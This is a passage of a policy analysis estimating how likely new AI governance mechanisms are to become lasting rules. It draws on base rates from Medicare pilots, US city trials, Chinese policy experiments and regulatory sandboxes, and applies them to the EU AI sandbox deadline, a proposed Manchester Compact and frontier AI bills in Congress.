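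Schemes without users usually achieve little, but a pilot with many users can still be closed. Primary Care First had 1,810 participating practices in early 2025, just before CMS decided to end it a year ahead of schedule. The rural hospital pilot, with 20 participants, has outlasted it. Low use does not always end a scheme either. Australia replaced its little-used first financial sandbox with a broader one.

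Support from established firms helped revive the paediatric drug voucher and make two SEC pilots permanent. But the CFPB twice closed a sandbox intended to help companies, and CMS made its joint replacement scheme compulsory over hospitals' objections. Exchanges that opposed the SEC's fee pilot defeated it in court. Hospitals have less scope to defeat CMS's schemes that way, because the law exempts some decisions by CMS's Innovation Center from judicial review.

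Several mechanisms ended suddenly after a change of leadership, including the Biden order on AI and the CFPB's first sandbox. However, accelerated approval has lasted through six changes of president, and both AI safety institutes survived a change of government. In China, national adoption became more likely when a more ambitious local leader took office during a trial.

New leaders can also change the standard for judging a pilot. *CMS Innovation Center (CMMI) Models* (2026), a briefing from the Association of American Medical Colleges, explains that the Center's 2025 strategy covers which pilots it will continue or end. One new goal is for the share of pilots that promote tools for managing health data to rise from 10% to 30% in a year. A pilot designed for earlier goals could lose support even if its results stayed the same.

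A hard evidence test, such as Medicare's, lowers the adoption rate by design. Passing it does not guarantee a useful programme. The diabetes pilot passed but then attracted few patients. Results can also matter without a formal test. The SEC set no fixed threshold for its tick pilot, but let the pilot end after it raised trading costs.

The last candidate is a default that continues a mechanism unless somebody stops it. Accelerated approval had one, while the paediatric voucher partly lapsed because Congress had to act by a deadline. The Innovation Center has the opposite default, since it must change or end a pilot unless it finds that the pilot works. However, the SEC kept extending its price bands and penny pricing, which would also have expired without action. The White House commitments had no fixed end date and faded anyway. A default may therefore help only when somebody's ordinary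 work already keeps the mechanism running.

### What 73 trials in American cities found

A study of city governments, *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024), provides better evidence on this last point. It followed 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019. The cities ran all of them with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes in how they deal with the public.

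A typical trial changed a letter or an email. For example, a city might send a simpler letter to a randomly chosen group of people who owed traffic fines and the usual letter to the rest, then compare how many in each group paid within three months.

Two to six years after the trials, the researchers asked each city department what it was now sending. They counted a change as adopted if the city had used at least one tested version after the trial, even if it later stopped. Cities had adopted changes from 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The team had also begun 27 other trials but abandoned them for logistical or bureaucratic reasons. Including those would lower the rate to 20%, so the rate for completed trials is too high for a trial that has only been announced.

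The main predictor was whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial.

| Type of communication | Trials | Adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already existed | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| New for the trial | 52 | 6 | 12% |

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to organisational inertia. If a city already prints and posts a yearly reminder about business tax, adopting better wording only means editing a template. If the city created the reminder for the trial, it has to find the staff and money to send it again. When cities did not adopt a new communication after its trial, they usually sent nothing afterwards.

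Other explanations fit less well. The gap was almost the same for paper and online messages, so printing and postage cannot explain it. It also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, so a general difference between well-run and badly run cities is an unlikely cause. However, the type of communication was not random, and officials may have cared more about letters they already sent.

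The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 30% of the changes with a statistically significant positive effect, 25% of those with a positive effect that was not significant, and 25% of those with no positive effect. Cities adopted changes with larger effects somewhat more often, but that difference could have been due to chance. They dropped two new communications that had each improved the result by more than 20 percentage points.

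Evidence seemed to matter more when a routine already existed. When cities tested communications they already sent, they adopted the tested version in 45% of the 11 trials without a significant effect and 90% of the 10 trials with one. With so few trials, the exact figures are uncertain.

Before the results came out, 118 people, including researchers and government staff, predicted, on average, an overall adoption rate of 32%, close to the actual 27%. But they expected adoption to be only 11 percentage points higher for existing communications, when the difference was 55. Forecasters can therefore estimate the overall rate well and still misjudge which cases will succeed.

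Officials may also care about outcomes that a trial's main result does not capture. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025) tested two ways of encouraging people in Japan to walk more. Paying participants added about 1,000 steps a day, while rewarding them with charitable donations had no effect. Local officials and company employees greatly overestimated the benefits of the donations. When officials chose between hypothetical policies, they weighed other outcomes as well as steps.

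The city result fits some of the regulatory cases. Penny pricing changed the size of an existing price step, and the home health scheme adjusted payments that Medicare already made. State sandboxes, in contrast, needed new applications, staff and procedures. But most of Medicare's unsuccessful pilots also changed existing payments, and the British financial sandbox was new when it began. An existing routine probably helps a mechanism continue but is not enough to get it adopted.

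The 27% figure comes from trials of cheap messages that city lawyers and officials had already approved. A duty on AI developers would cost more and face more opposition, so the figure is not a base rate for regulation.

### Rules that firms want and rules they resist

Most sandboxes offer companies relaxed rules, advice or a better chance of attracting investors. Allen points out that three of the four successes the FCA claimed in its 2017 review of its own sandbox mainly benefited the firms. Safety mechanisms usually place demands on companies instead. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, report an incident or delay a release.

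The public gets most of the benefit of a safety mechanism, but the burden falls on a few companies that can lobby, sue or decline to take part. This should lower the chance that the mechanism becomes a lasting rule. Companies were ready to campaign for the return of the paediatric voucher, but fewer groups are likely to defend a reporting duty when a new government wants to drop it.

The effect should be largest for voluntary commitments. A company may enter a sandbox because it wants a licence or investment, but it has less to gain from pledging to do costly safety tests. If the government has no way to check the pledge, the company can also neglect it without the government noticing.

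Once a safety duty is legally binding, its use depends less on companies' cooperation. Nevada's sandbox could not work without applicants, whereas the European Commission can demand information from an unwilling AI company. Companies can still fight the duty in court or try to have it repealed. A mechanism that adds duties may therefore be harder to adopt than a sandbox but easier to keep in use.

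Large developers may also support duties they already meet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before California's law required them. A law that requires every large developer to publish a framework creates relatively little work for these three and more for competitors that don't have one.

The record is too thin to measure the size of the adjustment. Eleven of the cases clearly added a duty or restriction.

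| Mechanisms that added duties or restrictions | Scaled |
|---|---|
| Medicare pilots that were wholly or partly compulsory | 2 of 3 |
| SEC price bands, wider tick and fee pilot | 1 of 3 |
| White House commitments, Seoul commitments and Biden order | 0 of 3 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 | 2 of 2 |

Five of the 11 cases, or 45%, became lasting rules, which looks no worse than the record of sandboxes. But the last two are in the sample because they had gained legal force, and without them the rate is 3 of 9. The Medicare pilots may also inflate the rate, because CMS may have compelled hospitals to join where it already expected success. Excluding those pilots as well leaves 1 of 6.

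Schemes that loosen rules also have a mixed record. Thirteen of the 18 American sandboxes had never had a participant, even though companies generally like lighter regulation. *Politics of policy learning* reports that an experiment letting Dutch dentists set their own prices came to be seen as a warning and a leading example of market failure, and that it influenced policy in other sectors.

The argument for a lower rate therefore rests mainly on incentives, with a few examples in support. It is reasonable to give a new safety duty a lower chance of becoming a lasting rule than a sandbox with similar legal backing, and a voluntary safety pledge a lower chance still. These cases don't justify a precise estimate of how much lower those chances should be.

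### How far the sample can be trusted

Many of these cases are included because someone wrote about them. This favours both famous successes and controversial failures, so the cases could overstate or understate how often schemes become lasting rules. The Medicare and Chinese counts are much more systematic, but they include only schemes that already had official backing.

The cases are also less independent than they look. The change of president in January 2025 contributed to the end of the Biden order, the CFPB's second sandbox and two planned Medicare drug pilots, so counting these as separate tests of the leadership explanation overstates the evidence for it. With seven possible predictors and only a few dozen named schemes, some patterns will also appear by chance.

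Even the best counts give only a wide range for the share of pilots that become lasting rules, because many cases are unfinished. About 104 of the Chinese experiments had no outcome when Wang and Yang's data ended. The share of the 633 experiments that became national policy would be 45% if all of those failed and 61% if all succeeded. For the 68 distinct Medicare pilots, the same calculation as of January 2025 gives a range of 6 to 38%, though CMS has since closed several of the pilots that were then open. Most AI sandboxes are too new for such a calculation to be useful.

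Other schemes have no clear ending. China formally cancels few failed experiments, so researchers often have to infer failure from the absence of a national policy. CCAF, a Cambridge research centre that keeps a database of financial innovation schemes, warns that a regulator's sandbox may appear to be running when it is inactive or has stopped operating.

Better records are possible but take work to compile. DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year contacting city departments, averaging four exchanges with each, to find out what had happened to 73 letters, emails and other messages. A similar survey of sandboxes would have to ask each regulator when it last admitted a firm, whether it changed a rule, and whether the scheme is still open.

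## How much to discount a newly announced AI governance mechanism

Forecasters often judge a new scheme only by its own plan, and even a patchy record of past schemes can help correct that mistake. Most of the schemes that failed had plans too. Forecasters can overlook this when a minister announces an AI testing programme with a budget, a timetable and three willing companies, because they can easily imagine it succeeding.

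### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague who knew the field how similar teams had fared. The colleague said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

Kahneman later called a forecast based on the details of the plan the "inside view" and one based on similar past cases the "outside view". In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained how to combine them. The forecaster finds the average for a reference class, makes a separate estimate from the details of the case, and judges how well such details have predicted results before. The forecast then moves from the average towards the separate estimate, but only as far as that record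 justifies:

forecast = base rate + r × (own estimate − base rate)

Here r ranges from 0, if the details have no predictive value, to 1, if they predict perfectly. Suppose the base rate for a new testing programme is 15%, and a forecaster impressed by the minister's plan puts the programme's chances at 60%. If r is 0.3, the adjusted forecast is 15 + 0.3 × (60 − 15), or about 29%.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which the British government adopted for transport projects in 2004. The government's guidance told planners to add 40% to the estimated cost of a railway if they accepted an even chance of overspending, and 57% if they accepted only a 20% chance. The percentages came from the overruns of earlier railways.

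The evidence that forecasting from comparable cases improves accuracy is fairly good but indirect. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference class forecasting with standard project management methods on real projects, and it predicted both cost and time most accurately. Chang and colleagues (2016) gave volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament less than an hour of training, which included looking for comparable cases. Their accuracy scores were 6 to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers, but the training also covered other techniques.

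A forecaster who has studied the record can still adjust too far from it, as the Congressional Budget Office did with Medicare's pilots in 2010. Adjusting for features with a measured effect, such as the existing routines in the American city trials, is safer than adjusting for a general impression that a scheme looks promising.

### From a count to a probability

If neither of two earlier pledges became a lasting rule, the raw success rate is zero, but nobody should conclude that a third cannot succeed. A standard correction begins with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the forecaster looks at any cases. After s successes in n cases, the estimate for the next case is:

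(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With 4 expansions among 70 Medicare pilots, the estimate is 5/72, or 6.9%, slightly above the raw 5.7%. With 0 successes in 2 attempts, the estimate is 1/4, or 25%.

The 25% comes mostly from the two imaginary cases. Under the same prior, the true rate has a 90% chance of being between 3 and 12% for the Medicare pilots and between 2 and 63% for the pledges. The second range is so wide because it rests on only two real cases. Both ranges account only for chance, not for the possibility that the forecaster has chosen an unsuitable class or that unfinished pilots will succeed later.

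### Using several classes

A forecaster can choose whichever reference class gives the answer they want. An enthusiast could cite China's finished experiments, at about 54%, and a sceptic could cite Medicare's 6%. No formula removes this problem, but a forecaster can reduce it by listing several plausible classes before looking up their rates, and then publishing all of them.

Suppose a US agency launches a voluntary pilot for testing AI models. These four classes all have some claim to be comparable.

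| Reference class | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Finished Medicare pilots, including joint replacement | 5 of 46 | 12.5% |
| American city trials of new communications | 6 of 52 | 13.0% |
| Chinese national experiments with no timetable | 152 of 404 | 37.7% |
| American and British AI oversight measures of 2023 and 2024 | 2 of 5 | 42.9% |

The figures range widely, from about 13 to 43%, but the reasons for the spread help in choosing an estimate. An American agency usually lacks a Chinese ministry's power to make a trial national, and both successes in the last row were institutes with permanent staff, which the pilot is not. A reasonable starting estimate is therefore nearer the bottom of the range, perhaps 15%. Someone who prefers 25% can say which row deserves more weight, and others can check the reasoning.

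The rows also measure slightly different things, from a city using a new letter once to an institute surviving a change of government. All four classes consist mainly of schemes that ran, so the estimate for a scheme that an agency has only announced should be lower. The city researchers completed 73 of the 100 trials they began, which suggests multiplying the estimate by about 0.7, reducing 15% to about 10%.

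### Multiplying the stages

Another method is to break success into stages and multiply their probabilities. A new scheme might have these chances:

- a 70% chance that it launches
- if it launches, a 50% chance that companies use it
- if they use it, a 40% chance that the government makes it permanent
- if it becomes permanent, a 70% chance that it survives a change of leadership.

The chance that all four happen is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.098, or about 10%. The last three figures are judgements. Multiplying only the first three gives 14%, which is close to the 10% from the reference classes. However, the same cases influenced both estimates.

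Each probability must assume that the earlier stages have succeeded. Otherwise, the forecast may count the same risk twice. Medicare's 11% already includes pilots that few hospitals joined, so a forecaster who discounts it again for low use will get too low an answer.

Small errors at each stage also accumulate. If every stage in the example were ten percentage points more likely, the result would be 19%, and if every stage were ten points less likely, it would be 4%. Estimates with many stages tend to be too low, because people underestimate the probability of each stage and forget that success at one makes the next more likely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Four or five stages are usually enough, and the forecaster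 should compare the result with a base rate.

### Withdrawal over time

For a scheme that is already running, the annual risk of withdrawal may be more useful. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its sandbox policy twice, and the two versions were in force for about 3.4 years in total. That is about 0.6 withdrawals a year. At a constant rate h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), so a similar policy would have a 55% chance of lasting one year and a 17% chance of lasting three.

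That rate is a poor guide to other schemes. With only two events, its 90% range runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 a year, or an annual chance of withdrawal between 10% and 84%. The risk was not constant either, since the first version lasted three years and the second four months, and both ended under a new director. The policy was also chosen for the sample because it had been withdrawn. Adding accelerated drug approval, which has run for 34 years without being withdrawn, would lower the rate to two withdrawals in 37 years, or about 0.05 a year.

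A better model would raise the risk when leadership changes. Lewis estimated, for example, that the risk for US agencies rises by 67% under a president of the opposing party. If the ordinary risk were 5% a year, a figure made up for illustration, that increase would bring it to about 8.4%, and the chance of lasting a four-year presidential term would fall from 81% to 70%.

### Every EU country by August 2027

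The new deadline for every EU country to have an AI sandbox is 2 August 2027, and one late government would be enough to miss it. Suppose that Spain's sandbox stays open and each of the other 26 countries independently has a 90% chance of being ready. The chance that all 26 are ready is then 0.9^26, or about 6%. For an even chance of all 26 being ready, each would need a probability of more than 97%.

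The record suggests a figure much lower than 90%. EU countries had to write the NIS2 cybersecurity directive into national law by October 2024. The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing that deadline, and 19 still hadn't finished seven months after it. Opening a sandbox also requires staff and applicants.

The ten countries that had made preparations or declared an intention, counting Germany's simulation, might each have a 75% chance of meeting the deadline, and the other 16 might each have a 40% chance. These probabilities are judgements, and together with Spain they give an expected total of about 15 countries. The chances are not independent, because a large shared sandbox could bring in many small countries at once, and another postponement would remove the pressure on all of them. Allowing for a shared sandbox, a fair estimate of the chance that all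 27 meet the deadline is about 2%.

The 27 EU countries are very unlikely to all meet the deadline or all miss it, so a forecast should estimate how many are likely to comply. It should count joining another country's sandbox as compliance, as the law does.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an international agreement on AI safety, which Britain will seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for the proposed "Manchester Compact":

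- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The same day, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

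The Compact does not yet have a text, signatories or legal force. The closest precedents are the White House and Seoul commitments, neither of which itself became a lasting rule. However, companies made those commitments, whereas the Compact would be signed by governments, which can pass laws.

Summit hosts usually get a document, but the most important countries are much less certain to sign it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China. Both signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the one at the Paris summit in 2025.

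The probabilities below are judgements. Each assumes that the stages above it have succeeded.

| Stage | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Countries agree a text by the end of 2027 | 65% | 65% |
| The United States and China both endorse it | 55% | 36% |
| Independent checks on developers take place under it | 30% | 11% |
| The checks continue through 2029, after a change of US president | 60% | 6% |

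The forecast probability that Britain will "get a Manchester Compact" is therefore ten times the probability that the Compact will matter. The third stage is the main obstacle, because a government can easily write a sentence about independent experts, but letting them examine a company's unreleased models is much harder to arrange. Even if the United States and China both backed the plan, raising the second stage's probability to 90%, the final probability would be only about 11%.

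The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which will provide an early test of the 30% estimate. The estimate is too low if the details include who will do the checking and what access they will get, and probably too high if there is nothing beyond the four aims.

### The frontier AI bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of the US Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

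| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

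The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quoted Beyer as saying they still wanted advice on the wording. Draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

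Under 2% of the bills introduced in the Congress of 2023 and 2024 became law (fewer than 300 of about 16,000). Clearing committee helps less than one might expect. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Congress seldom votes such bills down, so *From Proposals to Enactment*, a study of why the United States has no AI safety law, measures an "action rate", the share of proposed bills that Congress either passes or rejects.

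The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses. The chance that one of these three bills becomes law by then is well under 1%. It is more useful to forecast whether the next Congress, which sits until January 2029, will pass a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to undergo outside safety evaluation. The passage rate for single bills would understate that chance, because sponsors can reintroduce an idea, merge it with another or attach it to a spending bill. SB 53 followed the veto of SB 1047 in much this way.

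The politics have improved for supporters. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers, and *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that one of the two contenders for Senate majority leader has promised to advance bills that require independent evaluations. In exit polls cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Democrats will hold at most 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree.

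President Trump could also veto a bill, though this is less of an obstacle than it would have been in 2025. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement is in effect the administration's current approach. A White House task force has also told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

These stages, too, are judgements.

| Stage | Probability | Running product |
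|---|---|---|
| The House passes a bill with compulsory outside evaluations | 75% | 75% |
| The Senate passes it too | 45% | 34% |
| The president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | 70% | 24% |
| Evaluations are taking place by the end of 2029 | 70% | 17% |
| The next administration keeps them | 80% | 13% |

The SAFE AI Act's timetable makes the last two stages harder. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, those measures would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president took office. The new administration would inherit a regulator that had almost no record and no settled routine, and that few companies were used to dealing with.

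### What public forecasts add

Most public forecasts of American AI legislation are old or cover a different event. There appear to be no public forecasts of the Manchester Compact or the EU's sandbox deadline.

The closest match is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether a federal law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) shows that the forecast stood at 35% in mid-August 2025 and was no higher at the end of the month. The 24% estimate is unsurprisingly lower, because it covers only a law. But the Metaculus forecast came before the AI incidents of 2026 and the midterm elections, so a new one might well be higher.

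Forecasts of new AI rules depend on how the question is worded. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance for 2026 at 26%. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on 1 June (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), but it counts only if it imposes a new safety duty on a private company. A narrower Manifold market, *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, gave a 13% chance in October 2025 that limits on models above a certain size would become law by January 2027. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* counted only statutes, not executive orders, and the statutes had to regulate AI systems or their development. It excluded a law against publishing AI-generated intimate images.

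Very small prediction markets can give inconsistent probabilities. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, which had only a handful of traders, gave a 69% chance that a law on model safety would be in force before 2029 and a 66% chance that one would be in force before 2030. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any law that met the earlier date would also meet the later one.

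Prediction markets that use real money attract more attention, but traders can still give a widely discussed bill little chance of passing. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 5% chance of passing to the Clarity Act, which many people had expected to set national rules for cryptocurrency, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026).

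### A first step or a substitute

Given these odds, AI safety advocates disagree about whether a pilot or a weak law is worth having. Some see it as a first step that later governments can strengthen, while others see it as a substitute that delays binding rules by letting politicians claim to have acted.

A simple calculation shows that a pilot's effect on later legislation matters more than its own survival. Suppose a strong law has a 24% chance of becoming durable and a voluntary pilot has a 10% chance. If a durable pilot would do 40% as much good as a durable law, the pilot's expected value is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4% of the value of a durable law. Accepting the pilot is then a mistake if it lowers the law's chance by more than four percentage points, from 24% to below 20%. If it raises that chance, accepting it is clearly right. This ignores the cost of campaigning for the pilot, and the fact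 that a pilot adds less if the law passes anyway.

Several cases support the view that a weak mechanism can be a first step toward a stronger one. Congress later wrote accelerated drug approval into statute, and the American AI institute's voluntary testing agreements grew from two to five. The city trials suggest that it is easier to strengthen a weak reporting duty than to create a new one. But none of these cases shows what would have happened without the first step. Congress might have created a faster drug pathway anyway.

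The substitute view also has support. Jowell found that ministers sometimes use pilots to put off a decision. Companies made the White House commitments as a stopgap, but more than three years later no federal statute covers the same subjects. Britain's AI institute still lacks the statute that the government promised in 2024. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. If the Compact takes until late 2027 and then disappoints, Britain will have spent another year without such a law. Hickok and Rotenberg argue that the US Senate similarly missed a chance to lay the foundations for an AI policy in 2023, when it did much of its work on AI in closed meetings.

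These examples cannot show that the weaker step caused the delay, because a government that doesn't want to legislate will delay legislation with or without a pilot.

The evidence is clearer when a weak measure removes a stronger one. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI but "net-negative as written" because it would have overridden so much state law, and wanted Congress to fix it rather than drop it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued more broadly that a bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress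 could use up the political opportunity and prevent stronger regulation later.

Holding out on state laws seems to have worked. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, still aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national ones, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. By December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws. The midterm elections and the summer's AI incidents probably contributed more to this change than advocates did. The change also had a drawback, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

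Advocates should therefore usually accept a pilot that leaves existing rules and other bills alone, and refuse one that suspends state law or comes with a promise not to legislate. Schemes such as the Manchester Compact fall in between, because their only drawback is that they take up political attention. Britain could reduce this problem by drafting its domestic bill while it negotiates.

### Terms to ask for

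In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen sent the Senate its minimum terms for an AI law, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The coalition wanted binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and no override of stronger state laws. The record of earlier schemes supports all three and suggests several other terms.

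| Term | Case behind it |
|---|---|
| Every developer above a set size must take part | Clinics and hospitals joined voluntary Medicare pilots when they expected to profit, and many left when they did not |
| A statute or formal regulation creates the scheme | The FDA commissioner's voucher stopped when the commissioner left |
| The duty continues unless the government ends it | The paediatric drug voucher partly lapsed because Congress missed a deadline |
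| The first duties start within months | The Biden order's reporting rule was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order |
| The founding text says which results will lead to which decision | A court struck down the SEC's fee pilot partly because the agency had proposed no remedy to test |
| The agency publishes how often companies use the scheme and what it finds | The American AI institute still tests models but has stopped publishing its research |
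| Companies file through a report they already produce | Cities adopted 67% of changes to existing messages and 12% of new ones |

Some of these terms conflict. Writing a duty into statute takes longer than issuing an order, which makes an early start harder. A duty that continues by default may outlive its usefulness, so it needs a published review, though not an expiry date. A safety duty might also fail a strict test of results, such as Medicare's, because the disaster it guards against is rare.

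A California law, SB 813, already requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, with a date of 1 January 2028, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A companion law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors. A federal law could recognise the same auditors and accept the same reports. It would then have a working process from the first day, and a new administration would have less to cancel.

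If advocates can win only two terms, the best choices are probably compulsory participation and protection for stronger state laws. The companies that most need checking can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Protecting state laws limits the damage if the federal scheme stalls, because states can keep enforcing their own rules.
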